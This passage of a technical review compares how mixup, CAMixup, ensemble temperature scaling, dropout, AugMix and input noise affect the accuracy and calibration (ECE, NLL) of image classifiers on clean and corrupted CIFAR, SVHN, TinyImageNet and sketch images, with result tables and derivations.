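The same change triples the gap on clean images but halves it on corrupted ones. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Mixup also raised accuracy on corrupted images by 2.5 to 7 points, which further reduces overconfidence.

An ECE of 8% or 9% on corrupted images is still high. It is also an average over many corruptions, so it may combine underconfidence on mild corruptions with overconfidence on severe ones.

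### CAMixup: mixup only for overconfident classes

Wen and colleagues' correction, confidence-adjusted mixup (CAMixup), relies on some classes being harder than others. After each training epoch, CAMixup compares accuracy and average confidence for each class on 2,500 held-out images. In the next epoch, it applies mixup only to classes on which the model is overconfident. On CIFAR-10, it used mixup for cats and dogs in more than 80% of epochs, but for cars and ships in less than 10%.

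With BatchEnsemble, replacing ordinary mixup with CAMixup cut the clean ECE from 6.4% to 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 9.7% to 2.3% on CIFAR-100. These reduced values were also lower than those without mixup, and clean accuracy fell by at most 0.1 points. The corrupted ECE hardly changed, at 9.7% on CIFAR-10 and 8.9% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, the clean ECE fell from 2.1% to 1.5%.

They also combined both versions of mixup with AugMix, again using BatchEnsemble:

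| Training method | CIFAR-10: clean ECE | CIFAR-10-C: accuracy, ECE | CIFAR-100: clean ECE | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 1.02% | 89.5%, 2.6% | 2.96% | 67.1%, 7.1% |
| AugMix + mixup | 1.71% | 90.1%, 2.8% | 4.19% | 69.3%, 4.8% |
| AugMix + CAMixup | 0.45% | 89.8%, 2.4% | 2.35% | 68.7%, 4.4% |

AugMix with CAMixup had the lowest ECE in all four comparisons. Ordinary mixup improved calibration on corrupted CIFAR-100 images but slightly worsened it on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, where AugMix had already removed most of the overconfidence and left little for mixup to correct.

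CAMixup was less successful with deep ensembles. With it, their clean ECE was 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and 5.2% on CIFAR-100, lower than with ordinary mixup but more than twice as high as without mixup. On CIFAR-10, the best-calibrated deep ensemble used AugMix alone and had an ECE of 0.6% on clean images and 3.3% on corrupted ones. Adding mixup raised these to 2.7% and 4.3%, while adding CAMixup instead raised them to 1.9% and 4.7%.

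Wen and colleagues conclude that AugMix combines well with ensembles because it leaves the labels unchanged. Their CIFAR-100 results don't fully support this. AugMix halved the deep ensemble's ECE on corrupted images, from 13.8% to 6.7%, but raised its ECE on clean images from 2.1% to 5.1%.

### Scaling the temperature after averaging

Rahaman and Thiery propose a simpler correction, which they call pool-then-calibrate. The engineer averages the networks' predictions and then fits one temperature to the average. The order matters, as their results on clean CIFAR-100 images without mixup show:

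| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| Average of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.78 |
| Single networks, each scaled | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Average of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.86 |
| Average, then scaled | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.77 |

Calibrating each network before averaging gave the worst-calibrated ensemble. The scaled networks' accuracy roughly matched their confidence, but averaging them raised accuracy by 8 points and lowered confidence, so the ensemble became strongly underconfident. The individual scaled networks had the lowest ECE, but their NLL was much higher than any ensemble's because they made more mistakes.

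Rahaman and Thiery prove that this happens in general for two classes. If $p$ is the predicted probability of class 1, and $Y$ is 1 for images of that class and 0 for the others, they define

$$\text{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y-p)^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(1-p)\bigr]$$

The first term is the actual squared error and the second is the error a calibrated classifier with these probabilities would expect. The difference is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. For the average $\bar{p}$ of $K$ networks,

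$$\text{DC}(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\text{DC}(p_i) - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i,j=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_i-p_j)^2\bigr]$$

The last term grows with the disagreement between the networks. If every network is calibrated and any two disagree, the average must be underconfident.

They also tested ensembles of 30 networks trained with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| Method | Clean: ECE, NLL | Gaussian noise: ECE, NLL |
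|---|---|---|
| Single mixup network | 7.0%, 1.03 | 6.6%, 1.24 |
| Average of 30 | 13.9%, 0.96 | 15.1%, 1.15 |
| Average, then scaled | 3.3%, 0.91 | 1.7%, 1.06 |

Averaging doubled the ECE but lowered the NLL, so whether the ensemble improved the probabilities depends on the measure. Unlike in Wen and colleagues' tests, the mixup ensemble was also badly calibrated on corrupted images. It was probably still underconfident on noisy photos because its networks were trained on so little data and with so much mixup.

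This also explains why temperature scaling worked on the noisy images. The best temperature was below 1 in all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, so scaling raised confidence, which had been too low on both sets of images. On images where the ensemble is overconfident, the same temperature would make calibration worse. When Wen and colleagues added temperature scaling to CAMixup, it improved calibration on clean images but not on corrupted ones.

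Later work supports fitting the temperature to the whole ensemble. In *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) found that this had clear benefits on image, graph, tabular and text tasks. Applying one shared temperature before averaging worked about as well as scaling afterwards, as long as the temperature was chosen for the ensemble's performance. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found the problem outside image classification too. Its ensembles, which forecast the El Niño climate cycle, were underconfident at short range although their members were well calibrated. This worsened the ensembles' NLL and Brier score, and temperature scaling corrected it.

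### When mixup helps: a model that can be solved by hand

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, proved that mixup can either help or harm calibration, depending on the size of the model relative to its training data. In their simplest setting, the images of two classes form Gaussian clouds with variance $\sigma^2$ around the points $\theta^*$ and $-\theta^*$. The classifier estimates the centre from $n$ images with labels $y_i = \pm 1$:

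$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i y_i$$

Its logit is proportional to $\hat\theta^\top x$, so a longer $\hat\theta$ means higher confidence. Noise in the $p$ estimated coordinates makes $\hat\theta$ too long, and the classifier becomes overconfident. For large $n$ and $p$, the temperature that would calibrate it is

$$T^* = 1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\|\theta^*\|^2}\cdot\frac{p}{n}$$

If the two classes are equally common, mixup multiplies $\hat\theta$ by the average of $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$, which is 2/3 for $\alpha = 1$. In this model, mixup is therefore equivalent to temperature scaling with $T = 1.5$. If $\sigma^2 = \|\theta^*\|^2$ and there are half as many parameters as images, $T^*$ is also 1.5, so mixup calibrates the classifier perfectly. With 100 images per parameter, $T^*$ is only 1.01, so mixup makes the classifier underconfident.

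If a shift halves the distance between the class centres, $T^*$ doubles, so the same amount of mixup can be too much for clean images and too little for shifted ones. Zhang and colleagues prove that mixup's benefit extends to shifted data under a condition that always holds when the shift moves the classes closer together in this way.

Real networks are far more complicated, but in experiments with fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup similarly lowered the ECE of large networks and could raise that of small ones.

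### Does mixup still help after temperature scaling?

If mixup works partly like a fixed temperature, fitting a temperature after training should remove much of its advantage. Wang and colleagues tested this with four sizes of ResNet on four datasets. Mixup had a lower ECE than standard training in nearly 60% of the comparisons before temperature scaling, but a higher ECE in about 82% afterwards. On Tiny ImageNet, for example, mixup with $\alpha = 1$ cut the ECE of a 152-layer ResNet from 21.6% to 5.9% before scaling. After scaling, the ECE was 1.3% without mixup and 2.0% with it.

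Many of the differences after scaling were only a fraction of a point. But on CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 0.1$, mixup lowered the ECE of all four networks even after scaling. The experiments used only test images without distribution shift, where a fitted temperature works best.

Wang and colleagues attribute the harm to the soft labels. Blending images while keeping hard labels usually gave a lower ECE after scaling than ordinary mixup, but also lower accuracy. Thulasidasan and colleagues found that soft labels were needed for good calibration, but they compared these networks without scaling, so the two findings are compatible.

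To keep mixup's accuracy without its soft labels, Wang and colleagues blend the same two photos twice in different proportions and calculate each photo's output from the results. Suppose the "cat" logit is 5 for a blend with 80% of photo A and 20% of photo B, and 2 for the reverse. If logits blend as images do, photo A's logit is 6 and photo B's is 1. The network then trains on these separated outputs with hard labels. On CIFAR-100, one version raised accuracy by 3.4 points over standard training and lowered the ECE after scaling by 0.5 points. Mixup with $\alpha = 1$ raised accuracy by 3.6 points and the ECE by 0.1.

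More recently, *InstructMixup* also kept hard labels. Its ECE on ordinary CIFAR-100 images was 2.8%, the lowest among the mixing methods it compared. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) keeps soft labels but attributes mixup's limited benefit to its unrealistic images, so it replaces the pixel blends with more realistic mixtures that leave the objects whole.

### Strong mixup without an ensemble

Strong mixup can also overcorrect a network's confidence on clean images while improving its calibration on corrupted ones. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trained an 18-layer ResNet with strong mixup. Its ECE rose from 3.3% to 14.0% on clean CIFAR-10 images but fell from 17.6% to 12.4% on corrupted ones, where accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.3%.

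NoisyMix, which also blends the network's internal features and adds noise, overshot further. On CIFAR-10, its ECE was about 20% for both clean and corrupted images, worse than standard training in each case. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it raised accuracy from 49.4% to 71.6% but lowered the ECE only from 27.0% to 21.9%.

Hu and colleagues reduce the problem by penalising networks whose loss changes sharply when the image changes slightly. With this penalty, NoisyMix's ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 20.8% to 7.8%, while accuracy changed by only 0.25 points.

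The mixing strength remains hard to choose. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) again found that confidence drops quickly as $\alpha$ grows, until the network is underconfident. When Matymov and colleagues learned the mixing strength during training, mixup's ECE on ImageNet-C fell from 6.2% to 4.5% with almost no change in accuracy.

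## Augmentation, input noise and dropout under one protocol: SVHN and CIFAR-10

The studies of dropout, AugMix and mixup used different networks, training lengths and calibration measures, so their results are hard to compare. Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, compared many training methods on one very deep PyramidNet trained on CIFAR-100. Removing weak augmentation (random cropping and flipping) raised its error from 16.5% to 21.8% on clean images and from 45.1% to 48.7% on corrupted ones, but its ECE on clean images stayed at 8.0%. They didn't measure ECE on corrupted images.

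Ferianc and colleagues measured error, ECE and NLL on clean and corrupted images for twelve methods, including weak augmentation, input noise and dropout.

### Tuning and testing

Ferianc and colleagues first tuned the learning rate and weight decay of a network trained without any of the methods, then kept both fixed. This imitates an engineer who wants to add a method to an existing network without retuning everything. They then tuned each method automatically over 50 trials. In each trial, they trained a network with a different setting, such as a different dropout rate, and measured its NLL on clean images held out from training. Finally, they retrained the network with the best setting, using three random seeds, and averaged the results.

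They chose NLL because it reflects both accuracy and calibration. But the held-out images were clean, so the tuning didn't take performance on corrupted images into account.

The ECE measurements use ten bins and cover the clean test images and 95 corrupted versions of them (19 distortion types at five strengths). Every network made one prediction per image with dropout off, so the dropout results are for dropout used only during training.

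The baseline network trained on the original images, without even the cropping and flipping that most other papers treat as part of standard training. It therefore makes more mistakes than usual, but comparing against it shows the effect of weak augmentation. Ferianc and colleagues left rotation out of AugMix because one of their other tasks was to predict how far an image had been rotated. They probably also left out AugMix's consistency loss, since their training algorithm shows only the ordinary loss.

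### CIFAR-10: dropout lowers error but worsens calibration

For CIFAR-10 they trained an 18-layer ResNet for 200 epochs. For combinations of methods, "separate" means that each method kept the settings found when it was tuned alone, and "joint" means that the methods were tuned together in a new search of 50 trials.

| CIFAR-10 | Error, clean | Error, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, clean | NLL, corrupted |
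|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0% | 32.3% | 4.0% | 16.4% | 0.42 | 1.21 |
| Weak augmentation | 5.4% | 27.9% | 1.9% | 15.9% | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| Input noise | 12.0% | 32.0% | 4.2% | 16.7% | 0.42 | 1.21 |
| Dropout | 8.9% | 29.9% | 4.5% | 18.9% | 0.33 | 1.26 |
| AugMix | 7.5% | 18.8% | 1.2% | 6.3% | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Mixup | 11.0% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 7.3% | 0.40 | 0.91 |
| Label smoothing | 11.9% | 31.6% | 5.1% | 9.5% | 0.46 | 1.09 |
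| AugMix + weak, separate | 4.8% | 16.5% | 1.3% | 6.9% | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| AugMix + weak, joint | 5.2% | 15.6% | 1.0% | 5.8% | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| AugMix + weak + dropout, separate | 5.1% | 17.7% | 2.1% | 8.6% | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| AugMix + weak + dropout, joint | 6.6% | 17.9% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 0.21 | 0.57 |

AugMix was by far the best single method on corrupted images. Weak augmentation more than halved the error and halved the ECE on clean images, but hardly changed the ECE on corrupted images. Dropout reduced the error on both clean and corrupted images but made calibration worse.

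A rough estimate of mean confidence helps to explain these differences. The networks trained on hard labels were probably overconfident in nearly every bin, so adding their ECE to their accuracy gives these values on corrupted images:

| Method | Accuracy | Estimated mean confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.7% | 84.1% | 16.4 points |
| Weak augmentation | 72.1% | 88.1% | 15.9 points |
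| Dropout | 70.2% | 89.0% | 18.9 points |
| AugMix | 81.3% | 87.5% | 6.3 points |

All three methods raised the network's confidence on corrupted images by 3 to 5 points. AugMix also raised accuracy by almost 14 points, which closed most of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Weak augmentation raised accuracy and confidence by about the same amount. Dropout raised accuracy by 2.5 points and confidence by 5.

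The rise in ECE with dropout is several times the variation between seeds. The rise in NLL, from 1.21 to 1.26, is less certain, but NLL didn't improve even though the network made fewer mistakes. Dividing the NLL by the error rate gives an upper limit on the average loss per mistake, and this limit rose from 3.7 to 4.2. The remaining mistakes were probably more confident.

On clean images, dropout cut the NLL from 0.42 to 0.33, so an engineer who had no corrupted test images would have had good reason to keep it.

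Gaussian noise on the network's weights had a similar but stronger effect. It lowered the error on corrupted images to 30.8%, but raised the ECE to 21.5% and the NLL to 1.41.

On corrupted images, label smoothing and weak augmentation had almost the same NLL (1.09 and 1.10), but label smoothing had a much lower ECE and a higher error rate.

### SVHN: a network that is already overconfident

SVHN contains photos of digits from house numbers. Here Ferianc and colleagues used a much simpler network, with four fully connected hidden layers of 150 units each. Dropout looks far better in this test:

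| SVHN | Error, clean | Error, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, clean | NLL, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16.3% | 20.2% | 13.1% | 15.6% | 1.43 | 1.64 |
| Weak augmentation | 14.7% | 18.6% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Input noise | 16.5% | 20.2% | 13.2% | 15.7% | 1.43 | 1.65 |
| Dropout | 13.8% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| AugMix | 12.3% | 15.7% | 4.8% | 6.0% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
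| Mixup | 14.0% | 17.7% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| AugMix + weak, separate | 12.6% | 16.0% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| AugMix + weak, joint | 12.1% | 15.5% | 2.6% | 3.5% | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| AugMix + weak + dropout, separate | 13.5% | 17.0% | 1.3% | 1.9% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| AugMix + weak + dropout, joint | 12.7% | 16.1% | 2.9% | 4.0% | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Dropout cut the ECE on corrupted images from 15.6% to 6.6% and the NLL from 1.64 to 0.63. It raised accuracy by almost 3 points and, by the same estimate as before, lowered mean confidence from about 95% to 89%.

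But most of this miscalibration was already present on clean images, where the baseline's ECE was 13.1%. The corruptions added only 2.5 points. On CIFAR-10, the clean ECE was 4.0%, and the corruptions added more than 12 points. The SVHN experiment therefore mainly tests whether dropout can correct ordinary overfitting.

Mixup had a much lower ECE than AugMix on corrupted SVHN images but a slightly higher NLL, because it made more mistakes.

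Ferianc and colleagues also moved the settings they had found for the fully connected network to an 18-layer ResNet, still on SVHN. These are the results on corrupted images:

| SVHN with ResNet-18 | Error | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.2% | 5.1% | 0.41 |
| Weak augmentation | 8.5% | 5.8% | 0.48 |
| Dropout | 8.2% | 5.7% | 0.48 |
| AugMix | 8.3% | 3.0% | 0.31 |

The ResNet made less than half as many mistakes as the fully connected network and was much better calibrated to begin with. Dropout lowered the ResNet's error a little but slightly worsened its ECE and NLL.

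The dropout rate came from the fully connected network and may not have suited the ResNet, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture. A poor setting can do harm. When Ferianc and colleagues used the SVHN settings on CIFAR-10, dropout cut the error on corrupted images from 30.8% to 27.9% but raised the NLL from 1.55 to 1.96. But dropout also worsened calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10 images when they tuned it for that dataset, so a bad dropout rate can't be the whole explanation.

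### Dropout as a cure for overfitting

These results fit Guo and colleagues' account of overconfidence in networks that have fitted their training images. The fully connected network on SVHN looks like an extreme case. With an NLL of 1.43 and an error of 16%, its average loss per mistake on clean images could have been as high as about 9, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.01% for the true class. Dropout lowered that limit to 3.7.

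On CIFAR-10, most of the overconfidence appeared only on corrupted images. Dropout doesn't add blurred or foggy photos to the training data, so there is no obvious reason for it to make the network less confident on them. It may even make the network more confident, if features that work better on clean images also produce larger logits on corrupted ones. This last explanation is a guess, because the experiments didn't examine the logits.

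When dropout is used only during training, disagreement between thinned networks also can't lower confidence at test time. The CIFAR-10 result is therefore not evidence against Monte Carlo dropout, which lowered ECE on corrupted images in Ovadia and colleagues' benchmark.

Adding dropout to AugMix and weak augmentation also brought little benefit. In all four comparisons (two per dataset), it raised the error on corrupted images by 0.6 to 2.3 points and slightly raised the NLL. ECE fell in two comparisons and rose in the other two. Ferianc and colleagues suggest that methods can interfere with one another and that 50 trials are too few to tune several at once.

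### What small input noise does in theory

Input noise changed almost nothing on either dataset. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) helps explain why. It showed that adding small noise to the inputs during training acts like a penalty on how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its input.

The argument is easiest to follow for a network with one input $x$, one output $y(x)$ and the target $t$. Add noise $\xi$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to the input. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

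$$y(x+\xi) \approx y(x) + \xi\,y'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\xi^2\,y''(x)$$

Insert this into the squared loss and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\xi$ average to zero, and $\xi^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$. Leaving out higher powers, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(y(x+\xi)-t\bigr)^2\Bigr] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\Bigl[y'(x)^2 + (y-t)\,y''(x)\Bigr]$$

(Bishop's paper has an extra factor of ½ before the last term, which doesn't affect his conclusion.)

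The term with $y'(x)^2$ penalises steep outputs. The last term is awkward because it can be negative, but Bishop shows that it can be dropped. With enough data and a flexible enough network, training brings $y$ to within order $\sigma^2$ of the average target at each $x$. Averaged over the targets, $y-t$ is then of order $\sigma^2$, and multiplying it by the $\sigma^2$ in front makes it negligible. Training with noise therefore has approximately the same solution as training without noise on the loss

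$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,y'(x)^2$$

With many pixels and classes, the penalty adds up the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel.

Bishop also derives a version for classification. For two classes, with logit $a(x)$ and probability $p$ for the first class, the penalty can be written as

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,p(1-p)\,a'(x)^2$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the probability is 50% but only about 0.01 when it is 99%, so for the same slope the penalty is about 25 times weaker at 99%. Small noise penalizes strong responses to tiny changes in an image when the prediction is uncertain, but it does little to limit confidence that is already high.

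Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended this analysis to noise in every layer except the last. They found a penalty of the same kind for each layer:

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2\,\text{Tr}\bigl(J_k^\top H J_k\bigr)$$

Here $J_k$ contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the values in layer $k$, and $H$ measures the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. Layer 0 is the image, so its term is the penalty due to input noise. Camuto and colleagues proved that such penalties favour functions with fewer high-frequency components, so their output changes more gradually with the input.

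Their case for better calibration is less direct. Smoother functions score lower on common measures of model complexity, and Guo and colleagues had found that less complex networks tended to be better calibrated. In experiments with small fully connected and convolutional networks, noise lowered the ECE on clean SVHN and CIFAR-10 images and made the predictions less extreme. But these networks were much smaller than a ResNet, and the noise was strong, generally with a variance of 0.1 ($\sigma$ of about 0.32). When Ferianc and colleagues added weaker noise to their ResNet's internal values, with $\sigma$ at most 0.1, the ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images rose from 4.0% to 5.5%.

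### Why input noise changed almost nothing

The penalty grows with the square of $\sigma$, so it is 10,000 times smaller at $\sigma = 0.001$ than at $\sigma = 0.1$. Ferianc and colleagues searched values of $\sigma$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. Half of that scale lies below about 0.003, which is less than one brightness step in a 256-level image if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Choosing the noise strength on clean images probably lowered it further. Strong noise makes clean images harder to classify, so it tends to raise the NLL on clean held-out images even if it would help on corrupted ones. In Chun and colleagues' test, Gaussian noise raised the clean error from 16.5% to 19.5% and the clean ECE from 8.0% to 9.8%, so a search using only clean images would have rejected it.

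This explanation is an inference, because Ferianc and colleagues' paper refers readers to the code for the chosen settings. But the results also suggest that the noise was very weak. Four of the 19 distortion types in the test are noise, so training with strong noise should have noticeably lowered the average error.

### Stronger noise and calibration under shift

In *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021) trained an 18-layer ResNet with much stronger noise. They drew a new $\sigma$ between 0 and 0.2 for each image so that the network would not adapt to one strength. They tested it on impulse, shot and speckle noise, and left Gaussian noise out of the averages because the network had trained on it.

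They also proposed a version called DiGN, which keeps the usual loss on the clean image and adds a consistency loss between the clean and noisy images. For small noise, the consistency loss has the same form as Bishop's penalty.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean: accuracy, ECE | CIFAR-10, noisy: accuracy, ECE | CIFAR-100, clean: accuracy, ECE | CIFAR-100, noisy: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
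| Standard | 94.3%, 3.3% | 60.3%, 29.3% | 75.8%, 7.0% | 30.6%, 31.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 91.6%, 4.2% | 89.9%, 5.0% | 67.8%, 10.3% | 65.5%, 10.8% |
| DiGN | 93.6%, 3.1% | 90.9%, 3.9% | 72.8%, 5.4% | 68.4%, 7.8% |
| AugMix | 94.9%, 1.0% | 85.0%, 4.8% | 76.4%, 2.1% | 57.0%, 15.7% |

Training with plain Gaussian noise cut the ECE on noisy CIFAR-10 images from 29.3% to 5.0%, but clean accuracy fell by almost 3 points and clean ECE rose. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell by 8 points. DiGN avoided much of this loss, probably because the network still learned the labels from clean images.

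The network trained with plain noise had about the same ECE and accuracy on noisy images as on clean ones. Noisy images were hardly a shift for this network, so the result provides little evidence about how noise training affects either measure under fog or blur.

It does support the explanation for Ferianc and colleagues' result. The strong noise raised accuracy on the four noise types, including Gaussian noise, by about 33 points on average. A gain of that size on four of 19 types would lower the average error by about 7 points, even with no benefit on the other 15, whereas Ferianc and colleagues found that it fell by 0.35 points.

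Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis chose their settings for high accuracy on the noise corruptions, which gave their method an advantage that Ferianc and colleagues avoided. Together, the two experiments suggest that input noise must be strong to help, and that tuning on clean images won't find the right strength.

It is less clear whether strong noise also helps with other distortions. In Chun and colleagues' experiment, it cut the error on noise corruptions from 74.6% to 54.6% but raised it from 46.8% to 48.4% on blur and from 30.7% to 31.5% on weather. The gain on noise accounted for the whole improvement in average error. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), however, found that noise training also helped with non-noise corruptions on ImageNet-C. The strength of the noise was crucial, and the best $\sigma$ for a ResNet-50 was about 0.5. Drawing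 $\sigma$ from a set of values, rather than using one well-chosen value, made the network less robust to the non-noise corruptions.

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also tested DiGN on all the corruption types except Gaussian noise. They used two other networks and measured calibration with the RMS error:

| Network and dataset | Standard: accuracy, RMS | DiGN: accuracy, RMS | AugMix: accuracy, RMS | DiGN + AugMix: accuracy, RMS |
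|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 75.2%, 20.7% | 85.1%, 10.6% | 87.9%, 2.5% | 90.0%, 2.6% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 78.9%, 16.1% | 87.7%, 8.1% | 90.0%, 5.1% | 92.1%, 3.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 47.6%, 28.6% | 59.2%, 19.2% | 63.2%, 2.7% | 66.6%, 5.5% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 55.1%, 11.7% | 64.7%, 4.7% | 65.9%, 10.1% | 69.6%, 4.6% |

DiGN improved both accuracy and calibration in every row, and its gains extended beyond the noise corruptions. Based on the averages, the DenseNet's accuracy on the other 15 CIFAR-10 corruption types rose from an estimated 78% to 84%. AugMix was still more accurate than DiGN in every row and better calibrated in three of the four.

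Combining AugMix and DiGN always gave the highest accuracy, but the effect on calibration depended on the network. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis write that the combination had an RMS error 1.5 to 5.5 points lower than AugMix alone. Their results support this for the Wide ResNet, but for the DenseNet, adding DiGN left the RMS error almost unchanged on CIFAR-10 and doubled it on CIFAR-100, although accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by 3.4 points.

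## When error falls and calibration worsens: CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and sketches

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, dropout lowered the error but raised the ECE, while AugMix improved both. Ferianc and colleagues used the same protocol on two harder datasets, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet (small photos in 200 classes). On corrupted images from these datasets, AugMix and weak augmentation also lowered the error but raised the ECE. The NLL improved each time, so whether these methods improved calibration depends on the measure.

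### Corrupted CIFAR-100 images

These are the results for CIFAR-100. In the last two rows, each method kept the settings found when it was tuned alone.

| CIFAR-100 | Error, clean | Error, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, clean | NLL, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.7% | 61.5% | 5.8% | 7.4% | 1.85 | 2.69 |
| Weak augmentation | 26.5% | 52.6% | 4.8% | 13.3% | 1.07 | 2.44 |
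| Input noise | 44.3% | 61.1% | 5.4% | 7.7% | 1.84 | 2.67 |
| Dropout | 41.5% | 58.9% | 5.5% | 8.6% | 1.71 | 2.58 |
| AugMix | 30.1% | 46.1% | 4.4% | 11.4% | 1.17 | 2.04 |
| Label smoothing | 42.5% | 58.4% | 21.6% | 17.1% | 2.18 | 2.87 |
| AugMix + weak | 24.7% | 43.0% | 6.2% | 14.2% | 0.97 | 1.96 |
| AugMix + weak + dropout | 24.9% | 43.0% | 6.7% | 14.7% | 0.97 | 1.97 |

The clearest case is weak augmentation, which cut the error on corrupted images by 9 points but nearly doubled the ECE. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so the baseline's mean confidence on these images was at most 46%. If the augmented network was overconfident in nearly every bin, its mean confidence was about 61%, so confidence rose by about 15 points or more while accuracy rose by 9.

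On clean images, the same augmentation improved all three measures, so an engineer who tested only on those images would not see that calibration under shift had got worse.

The increase in ECE isn't limited to one network. When Ferianc and colleagues reused the settings from their 18-layer ResNet on a 34-layer one, weak augmentation cut the error on corrupted CIFAR-100 images from 61.3% to 51.1% but raised the ECE from 7.5% to 15.3%.

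### Corrupted TinyImageNet images

On TinyImageNet, AugMix and dropout show the same pattern:

| TinyImageNet | Error, clean | Error, corrupted | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, clean | NLL, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54.2% | 75.7% | 16.4% | 10.1% | 2.80 | 3.90 |
| Weak augmentation | 39.7% | 67.7% | 6.5% | 11.5% | 1.84 | 3.46 |
| Input noise | 53.3% | 75.1% | 16.0% | 10.2% | 2.75 | 3.86 |
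| Dropout | 43.3% | 69.3% | 10.3% | 20.1% | 1.97 | 3.69 |
| AugMix | 42.5% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 15.8% | 1.87 | 3.14 |
| Mixup | 54.0% | 75.3% | 16.3% | 10.3% | 2.79 | 3.88 |
| Label smoothing | 52.5% | 74.0% | 29.5% | 16.6% | 3.25 | 4.15 |
| Shrink and perturb | 49.7% | 72.4% | 10.8% | 9.0% | 2.38 | 3.64 |
| AugMix + weak | 37.2% | 58.2% | 4.0% | 15.7% | 1.60 | 2.98 |
| AugMix + weak + dropout | 37.4% | 58.7% | 13.1% | 22.7% | 1.73 | 3.25 |

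AugMix raised accuracy by 14 percentage points over the baseline and lowered the NLL from 3.90 to 3.14, but its ECE was more than 50% higher. Dropout raised accuracy by 6 points and doubled the ECE. If the calibration part of the NLL worsened along with the ECE, the refinement part must have improved by more in both cases.

Mixup and input noise hardly changed anything, which suggests that the search selected very weak versions of both. The search also selected at least one poor setting, since the label-smoothing network had a higher clean NLL than the baseline even though smoothing could have been set close to zero.

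Lower error doesn't always come with a higher ECE. Shrink and perturb, which periodically shrinks all the weights and adds small random values to them, improved the error, ECE and NLL on clean and corrupted images. With the 34-layer ResNet, weak augmentation also cut the error on corrupted images by 10 points while leaving the ECE at 9.9%. Dropout did worse on the larger network, with an ECE of 25.2%.

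### Black-and-white sketches

AugMix's operations may resemble some of the test corruptions, so Ferianc and colleagues also tested the networks, which had trained only on photos, on black-and-white drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. They kept the 200 classes that also occur in TinyImageNet, cropped the centre of each drawing and shrank it to 64 by 64 pixels.

| Sketches | Error | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
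| Baseline | 89.6% | 8.7% | 4.68 |
| Weak augmentation | 85.9% | 18.1% | 4.69 |
| Dropout | 87.6% | 34.7% | 5.48 |
| AugMix | 83.1% | 20.1% | 4.52 |
| Label smoothing | 88.2% | 5.3% | 4.70 |
| Shrink and perturb | 87.0% | 9.9% | 4.54 |
| AugMix + weak | 82.5% | 25.1% | 4.72 |
| AugMix + weak + dropout | 83.5% | 39.5% | 5.75 |

AugMix had the lowest NLL of any method, although its ECE was more than twice the baseline's. With weak augmentation, the network recognised more sketches than the baseline but had practically the same NLL, so its overconfidence cancelled the gain.

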